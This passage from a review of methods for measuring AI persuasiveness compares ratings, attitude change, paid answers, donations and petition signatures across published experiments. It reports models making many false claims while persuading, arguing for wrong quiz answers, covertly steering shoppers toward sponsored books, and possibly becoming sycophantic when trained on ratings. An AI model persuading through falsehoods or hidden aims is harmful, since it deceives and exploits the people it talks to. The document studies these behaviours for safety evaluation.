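In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) came closer to the comparison O'Keefe asks for. They randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either advertisements from The Real Cost, a vaping prevention campaign, or control videos. The advertisements got higher ratings at the first visit, and the adolescents who had watched them were less susceptible to vaping at the last visit. The higher-rated set of videos was therefore also the more effective one. Effects perceptions statistically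 accounted for the whole effect of the campaign, while message perceptions accounted for only a small part of it. But this was a single comparison, and telling a professional campaign from control videos should be fairly easy. Campaign teams usually have to choose between several serious candidates.

Defenders of ratings have also tried to show that ratings cause persuasion. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, tested both directions in five data sets and consistently found more support for ratings as the cause. At least two of those data sets were collected at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell which came first. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, used five waves of survey data from 1,128 young people during a national anti-tobacco campaign.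 Ratings predicted later beliefs about tobacco, and beliefs predicted later ratings, so the influence probably runs both ways.

Even if high ratings cause persuasion, they can still rank messages wrongly. Suppose that in the cycle lane example every extra 10 points of rating causes an extra 2 points of shift. The blunt appeal still produces the larger shift, because it has some other advantage that readers' ratings don't reflect. Among readers who give a rating of 60, the polished appeal produces a shift of 1 point and the blunt one a shift of 6.

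A team that can't measure behaviour can test whether attitudes differ after people read different messages, instead of collecting ratings. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe compared 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers had measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Asking people for their views on the topic therefore seems more useful than asking them to rate the message.

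### Ratings of AI

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, measured both how persuasive people rated an AI model and how much it changed their opinions. They had 1,000 people in the UK chat with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as taxing the rich or investing in space exploration. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others. Participants rated the model as more persuasive, warmer, more competent and more trustworthy when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed with them.

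The result for ratings makes sense, since people tend to call an argument convincing when they already accept its conclusion. The result for opinions is less certain. People who already agree with the model have less room to move towards it, although Eder and colleagues doubt this matters much, because only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale. A bigger worry is that people who give a strong answer tend to give a milder one next time, even if nothing has changed their minds. This drift looks like persuasion when the model disagrees with them and like resistance when it agrees. The researchers couldn't subtract the drift because the experiment had no group that chatted about something neutral.

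These ratings are a poor guide to which model changes minds, whatever the size of the true effect on opinions. A model that told people what they already thought would get the best ratings. A developer that trained its models to raise their ratings could make them more sycophantic without making them more persuasive.

Good writing may also inflate ratings. AI models write fluently, at length and with confidence, and readers can admire all of that without changing their minds. But in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found that longer and more confidently worded replies were more likely to have changed a poster's view. They analysed 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. A long reply may contain more good reasons, or people who write long replies may argue better. An evaluator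 who has only ratings can't tell whether a long, confident answer persuaded its readers or only impressed them.

Ratings that are high on every quality are also hard to interpret. People who have changed their minds may think well of whoever persuaded them, and so rate an AI highly for its knowledge, its honesty and how pleasant it is to talk to. In the Save the Children experiment, participants rated the AI above professional fundraisers on every quality, so the ratings couldn't show which quality, if any, had led them to give.

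### AI models as judges

Evaluators can save even more money by getting the ratings from another AI model. The model then replaces human raters, who were themselves substitutes for the people the message is meant to persuade.

Models' ratings match human ratings fairly well. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of pairs of arguments with 211 human judgments and found that they agreed 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was .62.

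Language models are much worse at predicting whether someone will change their mind. Chen and colleagues showed eight models the ChangeMyView replies one at a time and asked them to answer, as the original poster, whether each reply had changed their view. The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time (kappa .08 to .18). Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because half the replies had succeeded. The models' accuracy is close to the 58% that O'Keefe found for human ratings, although the tasks are different. Some mistakes were unavoidable, because a poster may have overlooked a good reply or not bothered to acknowledge it.

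Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many replies that had failed on the forum, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had worked, so the share of messages rated persuasive depends heavily on the choice of judge. All eight models were harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster.

Using a panel of models may not help much, because the eight models' judgments agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters'. Replies with new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A developer that used one of these models to choose the most persuasive messages would partly be selecting for the wrong qualities.

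*Ψ-Bench* (2026) also used ChangeMyView discussions and reports better results. Its judge model's scores separated successful replies from unsuccessful ones well. But the judge may have had an easier task, because recognising that someone has conceded a point is much easier than predicting that they will. The paper didn't test the judge's score for effect on counselling data that lacked patients' reactions, which suggests that the score draws on how the other person reacted.

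The choice of automated test can also affect which model looks most persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, on the same fifteen models. Three of the tests used a model as a judge, and most of the others scored how a simulated listener responded. Seven different models came first on at least one test. For the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only .25. Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which tended to rank near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was zero, although five is a small number to rank.

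Some of the tests may largely measure general ability. In one, models try to persuade a simulated listener to adopt a subjective opinion. The test's ranking of the models had a correlation of .90 with their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and instruction-following. More capable models may well be more persuasive, but a developer that already has those scores learns little from a persuasion test that closely matches them.

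Refusals also distort the rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 finished in the top two on four of the five tests of honest argument, but it refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every attempt at MakeMePay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. In a test where models had to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all models. On this test, the models that declined most often seemed to be the most persuasive when they tried.

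## Reported changes of attitude

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure the change in participants' reported attitudes and compare it with the change in a control group. As with ratings of persuasiveness, participants' answers have no consequences for them. But participants don't have to judge the persuader, so a model doesn't score higher just because people admire it.

The control group lets researchers subtract changes that would have happened between the two rounds of questions anyway. Suppose support for a policy rises from 40 to 52 on a 0–100 scale among people who talked to a persuasive AI, and from 40 to 43 among people who chatted about something else. The treatment effect is 12 − 3 = 9 points. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same starting average, so researchers often compare the final averages (52 − 43) and use each person's first answer to make the estimate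 more precise.

The control conversation matters most when the topic is AI itself. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a control group of about a quarter of participants chatted with a model about travel, while the rest discussed policy proposals. Half of the twelve topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, so using one might have changed participants' views. If the control group hadn't used a chatbot, the researchers could have mistaken that change for an effect of the discussion.

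### What makes a model better at changing attitudes

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this endpoint to find out why some models persuade better than others. They ran three experiments in which UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part, many of them more than once, for 76,977 participations. Participants answered three questions about the position on 0–100 scales before and after the chat. They could leave after two exchanges and still collect their full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

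The average persuasive set-up moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points more than the control. The table lists how much various changes to the persuader added.

| Change to the persuader | Extra attitude change (pp) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o holds a conversation instead of writing a 200-word message | +2.9 |
| Developer uses ten times as much computing power to train the model | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o version of March 2025 replaces that of August 2024 | +3.5 |
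| Second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Instructions stress facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Model receives information about the participant | +0.4 |

The researchers estimated the benefit of more computing power by comparing models of different sizes. The benefit was clear only among models they had given the same further training. Size had no reliable effect among commercial models, which companies refine in their own ways. Refinement seemed to matter more than size. When the researchers added a second model to choose among draft replies, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

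More persuasive set-ups also tended to produce more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or provide plenty of evidence. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the participant's views at length before arguing were both less persuasive than having no particular strategy.

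It is less certain that the claims themselves caused the persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions, and instructions that produce more claims may also change a reply's length or tone. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also imprecise because there were only eight sets to compare. The estimate was .77, with a 95% interval from .09 to .99.

Many of the claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, gives one possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*, which is that a model making claim after claim eventually runs out of reliable ones. Lying doesn't seem to have made GPT-4o persuasive, because a different model that the researchers told to make things up persuaded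 people no better. Measuring attitude change doesn't show whether a model informed people or misled them, so an evaluator who cares about the difference has to check the claims separately.

The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed, with about 30% of the AI's claims inaccurate.

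The size of these effects also depends on the topic. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares the experiments with another project, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by only 2 or 3 points on a 0–100 scale. In the same project, conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points. People had probably heard far more about Trump than about the ballot measure. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous by choosing which topics to test, and scores from studies on different topics aren't directly comparable.

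### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three studies of their 2026 comparison of AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues ranked AI and human persuaders by how much they changed participants' attitudes. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. To help the human debaters, the researchers let them choose the positions they expected to argue best.

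| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All four groups of human persuaders changed attitudes, but the AI changed them more. The ranking of the human groups is some evidence that reported attitude change reflects the persuader's skill. The researchers chose the tournament performers from 1,154 people for their ability to shift attitudes, and in new conversations they again did better than random laypeople. But they had also had more practice and could win larger prizes, so skill may not explain the whole gap.

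The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two studies, and none exceeded the AI's average. They found no sign that a few exceptional people had beaten the AI, which the group averages could have hidden.

In the second study, 43 debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made more factual claims. But their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

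The lead disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas debaters in the first study had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

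The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which supports the idea that the volume of information matters. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The human persuaders were also slower than they might be in a real campaign, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The result suggests that the chat interface can matter as much as the model in safety testing. A developer that tests a model with short replies may underestimate how persuasive it can be without that limit.

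Participants weren't good at noticing false claims. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that the partner had lied or made things up (r = .05).

### How long the change lasts

In the levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants the same questions again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

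The expert comparison had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants from the first three studies answered the questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'.

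The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, and some participants didn't return. But people who had talked to an AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained after several checks for bias from missing participants.

The ranking changed much less over time than the size of the AI's effect did. Measuring attitudes only at the end of the chat would have given an effect nearly seven times as large as the one that remained months later. Some participants may have changed their minds and then changed them back, and others may have moved the slider out of politeness without changing their minds. Either would explain the decline, but politeness can't easily explain why some of the effect remained after several months.

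How much the decline matters depends on the harm. If the conversation took place the day before an election, it matters little that the effect is small ten months later. One conversation also may not show how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it every day, and the researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

### What a shift on the scale means

These effects, reported in percentage points, are averages, and as with donations, many small changes or a few large ones can produce the same average. An effect of 10 points therefore doesn't mean that the AI persuaded 10% of people, so it helps to report how many people changed sides as well. In the expert comparison, 48% of participants who began opposed to a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

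The same distance on the scale can also mean different things for different people. One person might move from 45 to 55 and switch sides, while another moves from 85 to 95 and only feels more strongly. Two people who both choose 70 may differ in how much they care. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the groups, so the average still shows that the conversation changed people's answers, but not how much conviction a point represents.

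People who already agree with a position also have less room to move toward it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial support for the position was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial support was fairly high. A study that recruits more opponents of the position will therefore tend to find the AI more persuasive.

Most importantly for safety testing, a person can change their answer and never act on it. Someone whose support for raising fuel duty rises from 30 to 60 may not sign a petition, write to a politician or vote differently. Hackenburg and colleagues tested for this gap between answers and actions in their petition experiments, and the fourth study of the expert comparison measured donations of real money.

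### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can attach a financial incentive to some beliefs by paying participants for correct answers. Political scientists have used this method to find out whether supporters of rival parties really disagree about facts. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party often describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do. Respondents may believe their answers or may only be expressing party loyalty.

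In an ordinary survey, people lose no money by giving the answer that flatters their party instead of the one they believe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer embarrassing to their party is correct and a 30% chance that the flattering one is. If a correct answer earns $1, giving the flattering answer costs them 40 cents on average. They will still give it if supporting their party is worth more than that to them, but some people will switch to the answer they think is more likely.

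Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this in nationally representative American surveys in 2004 and 2008. The questions covered facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. A random group earned $1 per correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second, with a time limit to discourage people from looking the answers up. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that hurt the person's party from the percentage that were wrong in a way that flattered it:

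unpaid: 39.6% − 28.1% = 11.5 points

paid: 34.8% − 28.7% = 6.1 points

Payment cut the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half, although the estimate is imprecise (standard error 2.6). In the 2008 survey, another group received no money but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that received neither. The appeal worked about as well as the money. Much of the bias may therefore come from people treating a factual question as a chance to express an opinion.

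Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid participants for saying "don't know" as well as for correct answers. If only correct answers earn money, people who don't know the answer lose nothing by guessing in their party's favour. If "don't know" earns, say, 30 cents and a correct answer earns $1, guessing earns more on average only when they think the guess has more than a 30% chance of being right. Small payments for both correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and people often admitted that they didn't know.

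Cheering of this kind could make attitude change look smaller than it is. A loyal Democrat might privately accept an AI's argument against their party's policy but still leave the slider where it was. The bias cancels out of the treatment effect if equal numbers of people cheer in the persuaded and control groups and the AI doesn't affect how much they do it, but not if people hide changes the AI caused.

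Payment could uncover some of those hidden changes, but only where researchers can check the answer. They could pay for correct answers in the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* because they could check each one. They can also look up the unemployment rate, but they have no correct answer to check for whether the government should raise taxes. Paying people to agree with the AI would only get them to say they agree. Most of the political positions in these experiments concern what a government ought to do, so researchers could pay only for the factual beliefs behind them, such as how many people a tax affects. But a person could learn the right number from an AI without changing their view of the tax.

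## Experiments in which participants give up real money

When there is no correct answer to reward, researchers can instead give participants money, have an AI ask for it, and record how much they hand over. Participants who want to keep the money then have a reason not to exaggerate their support.

### Why a costly choice is informative

People can say they would give 50p to a children's charity because they care about it or just because they want to sound generous. If saying so means losing the 50p, some of those who only want to sound generous won't say it.

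A simple model shows what real money changes. A participant with a bonus of m chooses the donation d that makes this total as large as possible:

v(m − d) + a·g(d) + b·s(d)

The first term is how much the participant values the money they keep. In the second, g(d) is the good they think the donation does, and a is how much they care about the cause, which persuasion should increase. In the third, s(d) is how good the donation makes them look, and b is how much they want to look good or to please whoever is asking.

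When the money is imaginary, the participant loses nothing and the charity gains nothing, whatever the answer. The amount promised affects only how good the participant looks, so someone who answered purely out of self-interest would promise the full amount. Many people try to predict honestly what they would give, which keeps their answers lower. When the money is real, participants lose what they give, but they can still give in order to look good.

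As an invented example, suppose the bonus is £1, each penny given adds a + b to the total, and v(m − d) is 100 times the natural logarithm of the pence kept. The participant gives until the value lost by giving up another penny equals the a + b gained. They therefore keep 100/(a + b) pence, or the whole pound if a + b is 1 or less.

| Participant (invented data) | a | b | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
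| Keen participant, before the chat | 1.00 | 0.25 | 20p |
| Keen participant, if the AI increases their concern for the cause | 1.75 | 0.25 | 50p |
| Keen participant, if the AI makes them more eager to please | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50p |
| Indifferent participant, before the chat | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0p |
| Indifferent participant, if the AI doubles their concern | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0p |

If a keen participant gives an extra 30p after talking to the AI, the donation doesn't show whether the AI changed their mind about the cause or just made them eager to please. A control group helps researchers allow for the wish to look good that people already had, but not for any extra wish that the persuasive chat creates. An indifferent participant could come to care twice as much about the cause and still give nothing, so donations can miss a change of mind that an attitude scale would pick up.

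### How much people overstate

To measure hypothetical bias, economists need to know what people would really pay for a product. One way is to ask people the most they would pay and then draw a price at random. Anyone who named at least that price has to buy the product at the price drawn. People do best by answering honestly, because naming too high a figure could make them overpay and naming too low a figure could make them miss a bargain.

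Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both what people said they would pay and what they really would. The hypothetical figures were 21% higher on average. Asking people directly for their maximum price was more accurate than inferring it from hypothetical choices between products. Other meta-analyses, which included public goods, have found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two. Donating to charity is more like paying for a public good than buying a consumer good, so 21% may be too low for donation studies.

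If everyone overstated by the same percentage, hypothetical donations would still rank persuaders correctly. Actual donations of 20p and 30p would become stated donations of about 24p and 36p, inflating the difference from 10p to 12p. The ranking can be wrong if one persuader makes people exaggerate more than another, perhaps by making it awkward to name a small sum.

Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for more valuable products. They had expected this because people answering a hypothetical question can name a price they couldn't afford. In safety testing, hypothetical answers are therefore probably least reliable for large losses, which are also the hardest to study with real money.

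### AI against professional fundraisers

In the last of their four studies comparing AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI compete with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

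The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier studies. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in the petition experiments. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to the AI, 1,019 talked to a canvasser and 341 had a neutral chat. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Participants could then give away any part of a £1 bonus.

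The AI raised donations by 21.3p per person compared with the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6p (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise. The estimated difference between the two effects is more precise, at 14.7p (11.3 to 18.1).

Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of participants who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9p. Even if every additional donor gave the whole pound, they would account for only 6p of the AI's 14.7p lead, so most of the lead came from larger gifts. The size of the difference in gifts is harder to interpret because the AI's donors and the canvassers' donors may be different kinds of people. If the AI persuaded some reluctant people who gave only a few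 pence, they would have lowered its average gift.

Participants also answered 14 questions about their partner, two for each of seven persuasion techniques, and rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14. The biggest gap was 15.0 points, for helping participants plan how they would give. The next was 12.6 points, for building up from small commitments to larger ones. The gap was smaller, at 10.3 points, for explaining what a donation achieves, even though this was the only technique the researchers had told the AI to use.

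Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The order of the gaps fits that explanation, though the AI may also have used techniques nobody asked it to use. Someone with only the ratings would still have correctly picked the AI as the better fundraiser.

About four and a half months later, returning participants decided what to do with another £1, and the researchers detected no effect from the AI or the canvassers. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4p (−2.2 to 5.0), so probably no more than about a third of the original lead remained. The researchers hadn't preregistered this part of the follow-up either.

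The conversation may have only temporarily increased people's concern for the charity or their wish to please. Some people may also have felt that they had already done their share. Either way, the charity kept the money from the first round, as a scammer would.

### AI-written appeals

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared appeals written by AI with ones written by people. Each participant read six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. The posts were made up for the experiment, but the charities were real and the researchers promised to pass on the donations.

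Caffier and colleagues ran the experiment twice in the United States, with 658 and then 642 participants. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students trained in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 members of the public, who competed for ten $10 prizes for the posts that raised the most money.

The average AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus in the first experiment, compared with 12.7% for the average human-written post. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. These differences are statistically significant but amount to less than a third of a cent per post. Like the donations, participants' ratings of persuasiveness slightly favored the AI's posts, by 5.09 to 4.84 out of 7 in the first experiment and 4.81 to 4.46 in the second.

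They didn't rank every kind of post in the same order. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a different sort of person, and some weren't tailored at all. The table shows the results of the second experiment, with ratings averaged across AI and human posts.

| Type of post | Share of bonus received | Persuasiveness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
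| Tailored to the reader | 13.7% | 4.73 |
| Not tailored | 11.1% | 4.67 |
| Tailored to someone else | 11.0% | 4.50 |

Posts tailored to the reader raised more money than untailored posts, but tailoring hardly changed the ratings. Tailoring a post to the wrong person lowered the ratings, mainly for the AI's posts, but hardly changed the donations. A charity that looked only at ratings might conclude that tailoring isn't worthwhile. However, the evidence that tailoring raises donations is fairly weak, since Caffier and colleagues found no significant advantage for tailored over untailored posts in the first experiment.

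Higher ratings tended to go with larger donations (correlations of .34 and .38). But these correlations partly reflect differences between readers rather than between posts, so they don't show how well ratings would predict which post raises more money.

Caffier and colleagues did not include a control group that saw no appeals, so they could rank the posts but not measure how much any of them increased giving. All six posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so a better post could draw money from the other charities without the participant giving up more. The experiments therefore measured partly whether people gave up money and partly where they sent money they would have given anyway.

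### Advice that can cost people a prize

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm, because people who followed bad advice reduced their own chance of winning money. Each of the 888 quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. Those who had a partner knew that the advice might not be helpful.

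Participants competed for prizes instead of being paid for each answer. Among the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, the 50 with the highest scores each won £10 on top of a £5 fee for taking part. The 50 most successful human persuaders also won £10 each. The quiz prizes averaged about 70p per quiz taker, and someone already far from the top had little to lose by getting another question wrong.

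Quiz takers who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. The table shows the accuracy of those who had a persuader, with the difference from working alone in brackets.

| Persuader | Promoting the correct answer | Promoting the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 pp) | 55.1% (−15.1 pp) |
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8 pp) | 62.4% (−7.8 pp) |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. In one conversation, Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points when the model argued for wrong answers.

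Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was promoting 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. These figures include people who would have chosen that answer anyway. When Claude promoted the correct answer, 88.6% chose it, but about 70% would probably have done so without help. The change in accuracy compared with working alone is a better measure of how many answers the persuader changed.

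Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, which a test with a single question would have missed. At the start, people followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders' advice, but they then followed Claude's about one point less often with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude promoted the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it also became less likely to follow its advice afterwards.

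The prizes gave quiz takers a reason not to agree with their partner just to be polite. But they thought they were choosing the answer more likely to win, whereas donors know they are giving up money. The experiment therefore shows that AI can mislead people about facts when they have some reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that AI can persuade them to accept a loss they know about.

### AI and purchases

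Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether AI can steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a free book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A randomly chosen fifth of the books shown were "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
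|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its aim | 40.7% |

The big increase came from telling the model to persuade, since a chatbot with neutral descriptions did little better than the search engine. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, so their choices had consequences. But a sponsored book cost them no more than any other, so an AI only had to sway their choice among several free books.

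Salvi and colleagues then offered participants $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen $1 because nearly everyone in a pilot took the cash when offered $2. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most participants can't have wanted their chosen book very much.

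The chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose sponsored books, but it did not detectably change how many preferred to keep their book rather than take a dollar. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot genuinely convinced people, because if it had pushed them into choosing books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. The result is some evidence for their view. But they had predicted that the chatbots would make people more likely to keep their book, and they found no such effect.

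Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search engine, but weren't more confident that their book was a good fit. Among people whose chatbot promoted sponsored books without labeling them and wasn't instructed to hide its aim, only 22.3% said they had noticed any bias. Asking participants whether the AI had influenced them would probably have missed most of its effect.

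After collecting the data, the researchers found they couldn't send the e-books, so they paid participants the price of their chosen book in cash. This shouldn't have affected the results, because both participants and researchers had expected the books to arrive. In money tasks with a cover story, by contrast, the researchers know from the start that the recipient doesn't exist.

### What small windfalls can show

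Participants in the donation studies gave away money that the researchers had just given them, which people may treat differently from their wages. Economists study giving with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to share with a recipient who has no say. *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations* (Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki, 2022), a meta-analysis of these experiments, reports that people give more when they haven't earned the money and when the recipient is a charity. In donation tests of AI, participants usually give unearned money to a charity.

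Comparing the persuaded group with a control group removes some of this extra generosity, since both groups have a windfall. But a windfall can also make people easier to persuade. In the invented example, the keen participant's donation rises from 20p to 50p when the AI increases their concern for the cause. If that participant had earned the pound and valued it twice as much, they would keep 200/(a + b) pence, up to the full pound. They would give nothing before or after the chat, even with the same increase in concern.

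The sums are also small. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so the £1 bonus was about five minutes' pay. AppcoUK's donors had given Save the Children an average of about £36.50 each. An AI that gets an extra 21p out of a £1 bonus won't necessarily get an extra 21% of someone's savings, because people may check claims, ask a relative or take longer to decide when they have more to lose. A small bonus can also hide differences between persuaders, because two that each get the whole pound from someone will score the same even if one could have got £10.

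Small stakes are still useful for comparing persuaders. The canvassers and the AI both asked similar participants for part of the same £1, and the AI got more. Giving up even 20p also costs a participant money, unlike moving a slider on a survey. Small losses can also be a useful guide to harm, because a fraudster who could get a few pounds from each of a million people would do considerable damage.

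Giving to Save the Children isn't a harm, however large the sum. Many participants probably approved of the charity already, and the AI gave them reasons to act on that approval. To defraud them, it would have to get them to act against their interests, usually by deceiving them. Wanting to look good also encourages people to give to a children's charity, but it could make them more reluctant to hand money to a stranger with a suspicious investment scheme, for fear of looking foolish. An AI that raises a lot for charity may therefore be much better or much worse at fraud than its donation results suggest.

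## Studies that record both words and deeds

Researchers could save the money they spend on donations if survey answers always led to the same conclusion. Measuring how often the two disagree requires recording both in the same experiment, and few studies have done so with AI. The largest is a pair of petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in April 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

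### Signatures, donations and clicks

Both experiments followed the same basic steps. UK adults rated their support for a petition, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales. The petitions were real and covered topics from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of mother pigs. About four in five participants then chatted with an AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The others chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. After about seven minutes, participants rated the petition and the organisation again and said whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could go on to the petition form, and the researchers counted only completed forms as signatures.

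In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the persuasive chat raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The second experiment used some newer models, two different petitions and instructions designed to get people to act, so it isn't clear which change caused the larger increase.

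The first experiment also measured three other kinds of behaviour.

| What participants could do | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|
| Sign the petition | +12.8 pp |
| Leave the money raised with the petition's organisation instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 pp |
| Give away part of their own bonus | +4.9 pp of the bonus, or about 8p |
| Click the screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click | +2.3 clicks, or about 7p |

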